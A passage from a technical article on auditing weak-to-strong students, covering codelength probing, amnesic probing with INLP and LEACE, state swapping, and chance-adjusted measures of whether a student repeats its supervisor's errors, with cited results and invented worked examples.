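Erasure studies generally report the codelength of the erased attribute and treat a longer code as a sign of better erasure. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used this measure to evaluate their adversarial scrubber, with the online code and an off-the-shelf neural network at its default settings. They also reported the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 50 for guessing here. In one test, the language model had been trained to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the hidden attribute was the author's age group.

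| States probed | F1 for age | Codelength, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, no adversary | 59.0 | 295.4 |
| Encoder, adversarial training | 62.4 | 302.8 |
| Scrubber output, adversarial training | 50.5 | 315.1 |

Adversarial training made age easier to predict from the encoder's states as measured by F1, but harder as measured by codelength. The scrubber's output leaks least by both measures. But the training set has 160,000 binary labels, so a uniform code needs only 160 kilobits. All three codes are nearly twice that long, even for states from which the network predicted age better than chance.

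Codes longer than the uniform code mostly measure the probe's overconfidence. Differences between their lengths may still reflect leakage, but a method could also lengthen the code by producing states that a probe overfits more easily. On biographies, the scrubber lowered the F1 score for gender from 62.3 with ordinary fine-tuning to 57.1, while the codelength rose only from 448.9 to 449.5 kilobits.

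Saillenfest and Lemberger also reported both measures when they compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two erasers that spread out the states within each class. The table gives the results for gender in the BERT biographies, where guessing scores 53.5%.

| Eraser | Accuracy for gender | Codelength, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.7 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 193.5 |

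Of the three erasers, LEOPARD erases best and FaRM worst when measured by accuracy, but the order reverses when measured by codelength. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that the other two methods beat LEOPARD on codelength.

The figures are hard to interpret. If the code covers the roughly 260,000 biographies in the training set, LEOPARD's 193.5 kilobits come to 0.75 bits per label. A probe with that average codelength and accurate probabilities would be right at least 63% of the time, not 54%. The loss may have been computed with natural logarithms, in which case guessing with equal probabilities gives a loss of 0.69 per label and all three codes after erasure are worse than guessing. The codes are more clearly worse than guessing on the tweets labeled by dialect, where they took between 309 and 336 kilobits after erasure. With two possible labels, guessing takes one bit per tweet,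 or 176 kilobits for the whole dataset of 176,000 tweets.

An erasure study that reports codelength should also give the number of labels, the unit, and the length of a code that uses only the class proportions. If the probe's code is longer than this baseline, the ranking of erasers by codelength is not very reliable, and the study should use a more heavily regularized probe.

### What the number depends on

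Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the representation. They compare two representations of the same inputs. One contains the label itself, with random errors. The other contains the raw input, a string of *d* bits, and the label is 1 if the sum of certain bits is odd. The noisy label gives the shorter code when there are few examples, but with many more than *d* examples, a learner can solve for the rule exactly and the raw input gives the shorter code. With too few labels, an auditor could therefore measure more leakage in an erased student that keeps a noisy but easily read trace of its supervisor than in one that keeps the complete information in a form that is harder to decode.

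They found the same reversal in ELMo. With 461 part-of-speech examples, the word embeddings had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than the embeddings'. In the worked audit, the gain per label would also grow with the sample. If the auditor sent another 1,000 labels at 0.74 bits each, the total gain would rise from 42 to about 113 bits, or from 0.042 to 0.057 bits per label. An auditor who compares a student before and after erasure should therefore use the same number of labels both times.

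Whitney and colleagues propose *surplus description length* instead. The auditor chooses a tolerated loss ε and adds up only the cost above it:

surplus = Σᵢ max(0, expected loss after i labels − ε)

With a tolerance of 0.76 bits, the surplus in the worked audit is 24 + 8 + 8 = 40 bits, the extra code length needed to learn a probe that meets the tolerance. Once the probe has reached the tolerance, further labels do not change the surplus. If it never does, the auditor can report only that the surplus is higher than the total so far. For an eraser, a higher surplus is better. The surplus measures how much effort it takes to exploit the leak, which complements the gain over the truth-only code, a measure of how much leaks.

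The order of the labels also affects codelength, particularly in the early blocks, where a few unusual items can mislead the probe. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders. They also show that codelength depends on the training algorithm. For example, a high learning rate may produce a better final probe but a longer code, because the probe's early predictions are worse.

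Donoway and colleagues' measure subtracts from the online codelength the number of bits the final probe would need to encode the same number of new labels. If the probe trained on all 1,000 labels in the worked audit needs 0.72 bits per label on held-out items, the excess is 788 − 720 = 68 bits, the amount the probe absorbed from its training labels. They show that the excess is zero on average when labels are random and unrelated to the inputs, and they suggest using this to check the measurement. An auditor can shuffle the weak labels among items with the same true answer and run the procedure again. A clearly positive excess on the shuffled labels suggests an error in the set-up, while a strongly negative one suggests that the probe trained for too long.

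The block schedule needs to suit the size of the audit. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of their data, or 950 labels. In a class of 1,000 items it would be a single label, and the next probes would train on one, two and four labels. Starting with 100 labels avoids those useless probes, but each of the 100 then takes a full bit to encode. Adding later blocks helps because the probe then trains on recent labels sooner. If the auditor retrained after 700 labels and the average code length for the last 300 fell from 0.74 to 0.725 bits per label, the code would shorten by 4.5 bits.

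With codelength, too, an auditor needs to try several kinds of probe, but correcting for the choice is simple. The sender can use whichever probe gives the shortest code, as long as the message also identifies it. Identifying one of seven probes takes 2.8 bits, and identifying one of 195 combinations of layer, token position and penalty takes 7.6. If the 788-bit code came from the best of 195 candidates, the gain would fall from 42 to about 35 bits.

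A total in bits doesn't show how the saving is distributed across items. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a share π of the inputs contributes only about π × Δ bits per item. In one class of the invented example, complete knowledge of the supervisor's answers on 5% of the questions would save 0.05 × 811, or about 41 bits, ignoring the bits needed to learn them. The 42 bits in the worked audit could therefore come from knowledge of this kind or from a faint hint on every question. To distinguish between these cases, the auditor should list the saving on each label and check whether it is concentrated on one topic or type of question.

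## Removing the residue to see whether the student uses it

Probes and codelengths do not show whether the student uses the information they find. *Amnesic Probing* introduced a test of use for language models, in four steps:

1. **Show that the variable is decodable.** A probe has to beat always guessing the most common class. Otherwise there is nothing to remove.
2. **Remove it.** The investigator edits the states at one layer so that probes can no longer find the variable, then lets the rest of the model run on the edited states.
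3. **Compare with a random edit.** Any edit may hurt the model. The investigator therefore also removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, and only the damage beyond that counts as evidence of use.
4. **Put the variable back.** The investigator appends a short vector to each edited state that stands for the variable's true value, and retrains only the layers after the edit. If performance doesn't return, the edit removed something else as well.

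For the second step, *Amnesic Probing* used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe for the variable and takes its weight vector *w*. It then subtracts from every state *h* the part that lies along *w*:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The old probe now gives the same output for every state. A new probe may still predict the variable using another direction, so INLP trains one on the edited states, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe scores within one percentage point of guessing the most common class. Even a yes-or-no variable usually takes several rounds, because a probe's weights rarely point exactly along the difference between the two class means, and another linear probe can use whatever part of that difference remains. With *k* classes, each round removes up to *k* directions.

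### Probe accuracy and use in BERT

The first experiments removed six linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The unedited model did so about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
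| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without them. This is the clearest case in the table of information that is decodable but unused, at least at this layer. *Amnesic Probing* also reports that probe accuracy and damage are practically uncorrelated across the six properties. (The rank correlation appears in the paper as 8.5, which must mean 0.085.)

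That correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result. It uses raw accuracy, which is high for named entities mainly because guessing already scores 86.1%. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 with the damage. The damage was also always greater for properties that had more directions removed, so part of it may come from how much of the state INLP deleted.

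Full recovery would mean an accuracy of about 97% or 98%, rather than the original 94%, because adding the labels to BERT without removing anything raised its accuracy by three or four points. Accuracy after restoring grammatical relations falls far short of that, so the removal must have taken out other information too.

Averages can also hide where a variable matters. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, removing the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In the same version, the removal did much of its damage around the third layer, although probes could read the part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. An auditor should therefore run the removal at several layers and report its effect by type of question.

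### What more precise removal changes

INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove grammatical relations, and after an edit that large it is hard to tell what the model was using. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with INLP and two more precise methods, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection finds the direction between each class's mean state and the mean of the other classes, and removes all of these directions in a single step. For the three properties tested, mean projection and LEACE each removed 41, 45 and 12 directions, while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240.

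The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after targeted removal and, behind the slash, after removing as many random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

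With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used them. With the other methods, targeted removal always did more damage. Removing grammatical relations caused an 85-point drop with INLP and a 7-point drop with LEACE, and fine-grained part of speech replaced grammatical relations as the most important property. An auditor who used INLP could overstate the student's dependence on its supervisor many times over, or miss it because random removal does as much damage.

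INLP's results also varied between the two studies. For fine-grained part of speech, removing random directions left 56.5% accuracy in the original but 4.9% in the re-run, where INLP needed more rounds and so removed more directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run on one model and three properties.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because removing the same number of directions can change the states by different amounts. In the version with hidden words, states after random removal had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the originals (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.78 to 0.88 after mean projection. A stricter control would keep removing random directions until the states had moved as far as they do in the targeted edit.

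### Running the test on the student

For a weak-to-strong student, the auditor removes the weak label within each truth class, which requires erasing at most two directions. The main outcome is the *error reproduction rate*, the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student gives the same wrong answer. The auditor also reports accuracy.

Suppose the student in the invented case repeats 200 of the supervisor's 500 errors and makes its other 100 errors on items the supervisor got right. The auditor runs the student unedited, then with the supervisor information removed, then with random directions removed instead.

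| | Supervisor errors repeated | Other mistakes | Error reproduction rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 200 | 100 | 40% | 85% |
| Targeted removal | 100 | 100 | 20% | 90% |
| Random removal | 190 | 100 | 38% | 85.5% |

The rate fell by 20 points, and random removal accounts for 2 of them. The remaining 18 points, or 90 errors, are the estimated effect of the supervisor information. The student made no extra mistakes elsewhere, so the number of correct answers rose by the number of errors it stopped repeating. The 100 errors it still repeats may come from supervisor information that the edit missed, or from questions that are hard for both models.

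A single random edit is a weak basis for comparison, so the auditor can draw 100 and count how many lower the rate by at least as much as the targeted edit. If the targeted edit were no better than a random one, the chance that none of them would do so is about 1%.

Accuracy matters because the error reproduction rate can fall even when the edit makes the student worse in other ways. If the targeted edit had lowered the rate to 20% but raised the other mistakes from 100 to 250, accuracy would be 82.5%. This could happen because the student had been using the weak label as evidence, which helps on items where the supervisor is right, or because the edit damaged the student's representation of the truth.

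### When removal damages the truth instead

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that we should expect this kind of damage whenever the variable and the task are correlated. A probe trained to find the variable will also put weight on task features, even when it could reach perfect accuracy without them. Removing the probe's direction then also removes some of the task information.

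Their proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest items. For example, suppose a student's states hold two numbers, the truth and a trace of the weak label. Items that the supervisor got right sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The trace is stronger on errors, which sit at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). A probe that uses only the trace predicts every weak label, with a margin of 1. The items nearest its boundary are all ones that the supervisor got right, where the truth and the weak label have the same sign, so giving the truth some weight moves them farther away. A probe that gives the truth a weight of 1 and the trace a weight of 2 has a margin of 1.34, which is why training selects it.

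Projecting out that probe's direction changes the first number as well as the second. On items whose true answer is yes, the first number becomes 0.4 where the supervisor was right and 1.6 where it was wrong. Suppose the student answers from the first number only, after its later layers have added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Before the edit, it is wrong 16% of the time, regardless of the supervisor's label. After the edit, it is wrong on 34% of the items the supervisor got right and 5% of those it got wrong. The error reproduction rate falls from 16% to 5%, although this student never used the weak label. The drop in accuracy, from 84% to 73%, is the only sign that it would be a mistake to conclude that the student used the label.

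Replacing INLP with LEACE does not prevent this if the auditor fits LEACE to both truth classes together. In the simpler invented student, LEACE turned the truth into 0.5 or 1.5 depending on the weak label, with the same consequence. Working within a truth class solves the problem here. The true yeses at (1, 1) and (1, −2) differ only in the second number, so removing the difference between their means leaves the truth unchanged.

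Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers trained on data where the unwanted variable had only one value, so that they would not learn to use it. Removing the variable should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the variable is the presence of words such as "never". Whenever the variable and the task label were correlated in INLP's training data, the classifier ended up guessing. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy. In each case, a researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the model had been using the variable. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On synthetic sentences where the variable and the task label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier depended more on the variable when its accuracy began to drop than it had before the edit. The weak labels in the invented case agree with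 the truth 75% of the time, so the warning applies directly to a pooled edit.

More recent evidence supports the premise that probes absorb correlated features. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared ordinary probes with probes trained after erasing a nuisance variable. When the nuisance was strongly correlated with the concept in the training data, erasing it reduced the probe's sensitivity to the nuisance from 0.83 to 0.34 in the most extreme case. Decodability changed by at most 0.05 across the 20 comparisons, so the drop in sensitivity would hardly have been visible in a probe's score.

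Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that earlier critics had shown these flaws only for linear removal, and only by testing whether a model could be fine-tuned to use the variable again. The objection about fine-tuning does not fit Kumar and colleagues well, because their main experiments kept the task classifier frozen. Canby and colleagues make a stronger objection, that the critics had not tested *counterfactual* edits, which change the variable to another value instead of removing it.

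They propose measuring the quality of an edit before interpreting its effect. To do this, they apply new probes to the edited states, trained on separate data in which the removed variable is independent of other properties. *Completeness* is 1 if the probe for the removed variable assigns equal probability to every value, and 0 if it assigns all the probability to one value. For a yes-or-no variable, a probe that assigns 70% to one answer is 0.2 away from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. *Selectivity* is 1 if the probes for other properties give the same probabilities as before the edit. The edit's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

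Canby and colleagues applied this to BERT, using sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject even when a noun of a different number comes just before the verb. Counterfactual edits were more complete and more reliable than removal at every layer, and the more reliable methods changed BERT's behavior more. No method was reliable at every layer. The reply therefore supports interventions in general more than it supports removal, and it rests on one model and one task.

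An auditor of weak-to-strong students can borrow three checks from this dispute.

- **Edit a clean student.** The auditor fits the same kind of edit to a student trained on the ground truth, which has never seen a weak label. If its error reproduction rate falls as much, the procedure manufactures evidence of copying.
- **Score the errors against a clean student.** The spuriousness score of Kumar and colleagues compares a model's accuracy on items where variable and task disagree with a clean model's accuracy on the same items. Here those items are the supervisor's errors. If a truth-trained student gets 90% of them right and the audited student 60%, the score is 1 − 60/90 = 0.33. After targeted removal, at 80%, it is 0.11.
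- **Measure completeness and selectivity.** The validation probes train on items that balance supervisor errors and correct answers within each truth class. One probe checks that the weak label has gone and another that the truth remains.

### Decodable features that the model does not use

Much of what a probe reads may not affect a model's answers, even when the probe's direction does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer wrongly. A linear probe on one layer separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each of the layer's states as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each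 would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False".

The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features closest to the probe's direction made up more of the state's length than the shared ones (13.9% against 5.7%), so the size of the edit does not explain the difference. The order was the same across five random seeds. Ranking the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap to 12.2% against 8.5%.

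The title overstates what the experiment shows. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the decodable direction did influence the model. The probe's weights did not show which features carried that influence. Removing 16 features chosen by both their probe weights and how strongly they fire flipped 17.6%. These results come from one layer of one model.

The direction of the flips matters for an audit. Removing the shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The edit had pushed the model towards one answer without making it more honest. Similarly, an edit that makes a student say yes more often will correct wrong noes it learned from the supervisor but produce more wrong yeses. An auditor can detect this by reporting the error reproduction rate separately for each true answer.

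A model can also give a wrong answer when its internal states contain the right one, at least in synthetic tasks. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small language models prompts that assign values to named keys, followed by filler text and a question about one key. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 20% of trials. When it named a wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With 512 filler tokens, the model never answered correctly, but the probe still recovered the correct value 39% of the time. At a middle layer, the probe recovered only 8% and 3%, respectively.

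Karim and colleagues define the information available to a model as the mutual information between its state and the correct value, and the information it uses as the mutual information between its output and that value. If a probe extracts more bits from the state than the output carries, the model leaves some information unused. The same comparison works for the weak label. Given the truth, the unedited student's answers in the invented case carry 0.10 bits per item about the supervisor's label. A probe that extracted 0.2 bits would show that the states hold supervisor information that is missing from the answers. A probe that extracted only 0.07 bits, as in the last block of the worked codelength audit, must have missed something, either in the states it read or at another layer or token position.

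### What an unchanged error rate leaves open

Suppose instead that the error reproduction rate stays at 40% after targeted removal. The student may not be using the information, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that unchanged performance does not establish this. Redundant copies of the information or other pathways may preserve the behavior.

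If fresh probes find the weak label again in later layers, the edit was too narrow, and the auditor should repeat it at every layer and position together. The effect of an edit can also depend on its location. In BERT, removing phrase boundaries at the last layer did not lower accuracy, but removing them at some of the middle layers did when words were masked.

The student may also use the residue nonlinearly. Mean projection, LEACE and INLP remove only what linear probes can find, so the tiny displacement that only boosted trees detected in Samanta and colleagues' toy networks would survive them. If nonlinear probes found the residue, the auditor needs a nonlinear eraser for this test, which carries a greater risk of damage.

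The rest of the network may also compensate for the edit, or the edit's effects may cancel out. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing their top 96 shared features flipped 31% of the answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answer the opposite way. A student could likewise use one feature that pushes it towards the supervisor's answer and another that pushes it away, so removing both might change nothing. Removing directions one at a time, and recording the rate after each, makes such cancellation visible.

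Removing the residue may change the student's confidence without changing its answers. *Amnesic Probing* therefore also measures how far the model's distribution over words shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student chooses between two answers, the auditor can record the probability it gives to the supervisor's answer on each item, before and after the edit. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the error reproduction rate unchanged, but it is evidence that the student uses the residue.

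### Swapping states between items

Removal leaves the student with a value it may never have encountered. If a coordinate is +1 when the supervisor's answer is yes and −1 when it is no, its average among the true yeses in the invented case is 0.5, and removal sets the coordinate to a single value like that for all of them. A complementary test inserts a value from another item. Researchers call the general method activation patching, and Barez and colleagues describe a version that swaps only the part of the state a probe reads.

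For the student, the auditor pairs items that have the same true answer and different weak labels. Suppose the true answer is yes on both A and B, and the supervisor said yes on A and no on B. The auditor runs the student on both, and at one layer and token position replaces B's component along the supervisor direction *w* with A's:

h_B′ = h_B + ((h_A·w − h_B·w) / ‖w‖²) w

The rest of B's state stays the same, and the student finishes its computation. If the student uses the component, it should now be less likely to repeat the supervisor's "no" on B. The reverse swap, from B into A, should make it more likely to answer "no" on an item it would otherwise get right. This second prediction is useful because general damage to the student would seldom reduce mistakes on one set of items and increase them on the other.

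In the invented case, each of the 500 supervisor errors can be paired with a question that has the same true answer and that the supervisor got right. Suppose the student repeats 200 of the errors before the swap and 110 after it, while its mistakes on the partner questions rise from 33 to 120. The auditor then repeats the swap with partners that share both the true answer and the weak label. If the student still repeats about 200 errors, the first swap's effect came from the supervisor's answer and not from mixing the states of two questions.

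Karim and colleagues similarly copied the whole outputs of single layers from runs where the model was right into runs where it was wrong, and measured how much of the correct answer's lead returned. In three model families, the late attention layers restored the correct value, while the late feed-forward layers corrupted it.

A swap can fail for some of the same reasons as removal. If the network holds a second copy of the weak label elsewhere, that copy keeps the old value, and the student may follow it. Copying the whole state at the last token would avoid this, but it would also carry over the student's own answer to the other question. A successful swap shows that the component can change the student's answer, but the edit may do this through a pathway that the student does not normally use.

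The auditor can use each test to check the other. If removal lowers the error reproduction rate but swaps have no effect, the removal probably damaged something else, and the auditor should recheck how selective it was. If swaps change the answers but removal does not, the student can use the component, and a redundant copy or later compensation may be masking the effect of removal.

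## Testing whether the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes

The student in the invented case repeats 200 of its supervisor's 500 errors, so its error reproduction rate is 40%. That figure alone doesn't prove copying, because two models can miss the same questions by coincidence or because the questions are hard. An auditor has to estimate how many of those errors the student would have made without copying and subtract them from the 200. This test uses only answers, so unlike probing and removal, it works on a student whose internal states the auditor can't inspect.

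### Agreement and its two parts

*Agreement* is the share of items on which the student gives the same answer as the supervisor. Auditors can measure it without knowing the correct answers, so they can use many items. But a student can agree with its supervisor because both are right or both are wrong. If auditors have trusted answers, they can compute agreement separately for the items the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. Agreement on the items it got wrong is the error reproduction rate.

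If the student's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, the student would be wrong on 15% of any group of items. It would repeat 75 of the 500 supervisor errors and agree with the supervisor on 1,275 of the other 1,500 items, for a total of 1,350 items, or 67.5%. The invented student agrees on 1,600, or 80%. The table adds three other possible students. All five are 85% accurate and recover half of the performance gap.

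| Supervisor errors repeated | Other mistakes | Agreement | Agreement where the supervisor is right | Error reproduction rate | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 60% | 80% | 0% | −0.23 |
| 75 | 225 | 67.5% | 85% | 15% | 0 |
| 140 | 160 | 74% | 89.3% | 28% | 0.20 |
| 200 | 100 | 80% | 93.3% | 40% | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 60% | 0.69 |

Comparing agreement with the supervisor's accuracy gives a quick first reading, because

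agreement − supervisor accuracy = (supervisor errors repeated − other mistakes) / number of items

Agreement is therefore higher than the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the student makes more mistakes on the supervisor's errors than on all other items combined. If the supervisor is right more than half the time, unrelated errors would not produce this on average. But a student can repeat the supervisor's errors more often than chance even when agreement is below the supervisor's accuracy. For example, a student that repeats 140 errors agrees with its supervisor on 74% of items, just under the supervisor's 75% accuracy, yet it repeats nearly twice as many errors as chance would produce.

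With 2,000 items, chance is easy to rule out. A student with unrelated errors would repeat between about 61 and 89 of the supervisor's 500 errors 95% of the time, far fewer than the 200 that make up the 40% rate. That rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 100 trusted items, there would be only 25 supervisor errors, and the margin would grow to 19 points.

### Correcting similarity for chance

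The last column of the table is *error consistency*, a measure originally used to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two models achieve:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed term is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected term is the share that two unrelated models with these accuracies would reach, here 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675. For the hypothetical student, the result is (0.80 − 0.675) / 0.325, or 0.38. An auditor can use the measure to compare students of different accuracy, but it can reach 1 only when the student and supervisor are equally accurate. With 300 student errors and 500 supervisor errors, it cannot exceed 0.69.

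*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends error consistency to address two limitations. First, on questions with more than two options, error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong options. Two models that always choose different wrong options would score 1. Second, it does not account for the probabilities models assign to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their predictions are almost identical, but their top answers differ.

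Their measure, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula and changes its two terms:

observed = average over items of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The observed term is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. When there are two options and each model gives its chosen answer a probability of 1, CAPA equals error consistency.

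Using probabilities can also make CAPA miss similarity. Suppose two copies of one model each assign 60% probability to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question. The observed and expected terms are both 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so CAPA is 0 even though the models are identical. An auditor whose student is often unsure should compute CAPA both with the probabilities and with the chosen answers alone.

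### Imitation in trained students

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels without any special technique and measured how often the students agreed with their supervisor. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling and at every model size. They take this as a sign of imitation, but the student and supervisor could have shared some errors because the questions were hard.

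Burns and colleagues' training curves are better evidence, because the questions do not get harder as training goes on. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy against the true answers often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every training example once, so it can't have been memorizing answers to repeated examples. They infer that it was learning the supervisor's errors in general.

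They estimated the harm by stopping training when accuracy on the truth was highest. A real developer would lack the correct answers needed to do this, and picking the best of several noisy measurements slightly overstates the benefit. On the language tasks, stopping there raised the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping at the best fit to the weak labels. On reward modeling, the gain was about 5 points. In the invented case, 15 points would be 3 points of accuracy, or 60 more correct answers out of 2,000. An auditor with several checkpoints from the student's training can check for the same pattern by computing the error reproduction rate for each one.

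A theoretical model reproduces this rise and fall. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a linear image network that supervises a two-layer nonlinear one. When data are abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training too long can make it worse.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to fit those errors and trained on the same imitation objective. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models from limited data. But larger students are also more accurate, which by itself lowers their agreement with the supervisor's errors. If the student's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, this agreement would fall from 15% to 5% as the student's accuracy rose from 85% to 95%. A chance-adjusted measure would show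 how much of the trend remains after accounting for accuracy.

The confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions, substantially lowered agreement with the supervisor, mainly on items where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so the student matched the true answers more often than it matched its training labels. On yes-or-no questions, this happens whenever the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. The invented student also meets this condition, with 80% agreement and 85% accuracy, so the condition is easy to meet.

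EleutherAI's replication, in which the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, gives clearer evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor than that the confidence loss helps. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but neither of two significance tests reached the usual threshold (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). The models may have been too close in size for the loss to help much, since Burns and colleagues saw large benefits only when the gap was wide. The replication measured how well the models ranked answers, not which errors the student repeated, so its evidence on imitation is indirect. One experiment removed the 10% of training items on which a probe disagreed most with the weak label. The student did worse than with ordinary training,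 though it should have improved if the removed labels were mostly supervisor errors.

Similarity between the two models before training also predicts how much the student will gain. Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 tasks, using the confidence loss. They computed CAPA between the supervisor and the untrained student on validation items. Its correlation with the student's later improvement was −0.85, so students tended to gain more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike. Controlling for the difference in the models' accuracy reduced the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues say that the result does not establish a cause. It also doesn't measure copying, because they computed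 similarity before the student saw any weak labels. To measure copying, an auditor should compare CAPA on the same items before and after weak training.

### Errors that are easy or impossible to copy

Two equally accurate supervisors can leave very different traces in a student. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear probes on the internal states of a language model answering science questions. In their first setup, each supervisor was a probe that read only the first *k* coordinates of the states, and the student was a probe that read more of them. The student could copy its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra coordinates. It barely improved on its supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was correct. Agreement did not reach 100%, probably because the student had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

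Next they replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones, flipping correct labels until the labels were as accurate as before. No student can predict such errors, and the students ended up substantially more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The students averaged out the flips but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, so they were roughly as accurate as the supervisor without the flips.

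That result makes the error reproduction rate harder to interpret. Suppose the invented supervisor follows a fixed rule that is right on 85% of items, and one answer in seven is then flipped at random, leaving 75% right. A student that learns the rule perfectly is 85% accurate. It repeats the 257 of the 500 errors that come from the rule and none of the 243 that come from the flips. Its error reproduction rate is only 51%, even though it has copied everything learnable about its supervisor. If the supervisor is a person, the auditor can have them answer some items twice. Errors that don't recur are mostly noise, and the auditor can report the rate for the recurring ones separately.

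Burns and colleagues also built sets of weak labels for their language tasks that had the same error rate but placed the errors differently. The errors fell on random items, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where a strong model trained on true labels was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently correct. Generalization varied widely between these sets. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students began to overfit much sooner than with a real weak model's errors. With random errors, they often kept improving. Burns and colleagues caution that random errors generalize well but look nothing like the errors that people will make. For the same reason, an audit that finds no copied errors in a student whose supervisor erred at random is a very weak test of the eraser or training method.

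### When both models fail on hard questions

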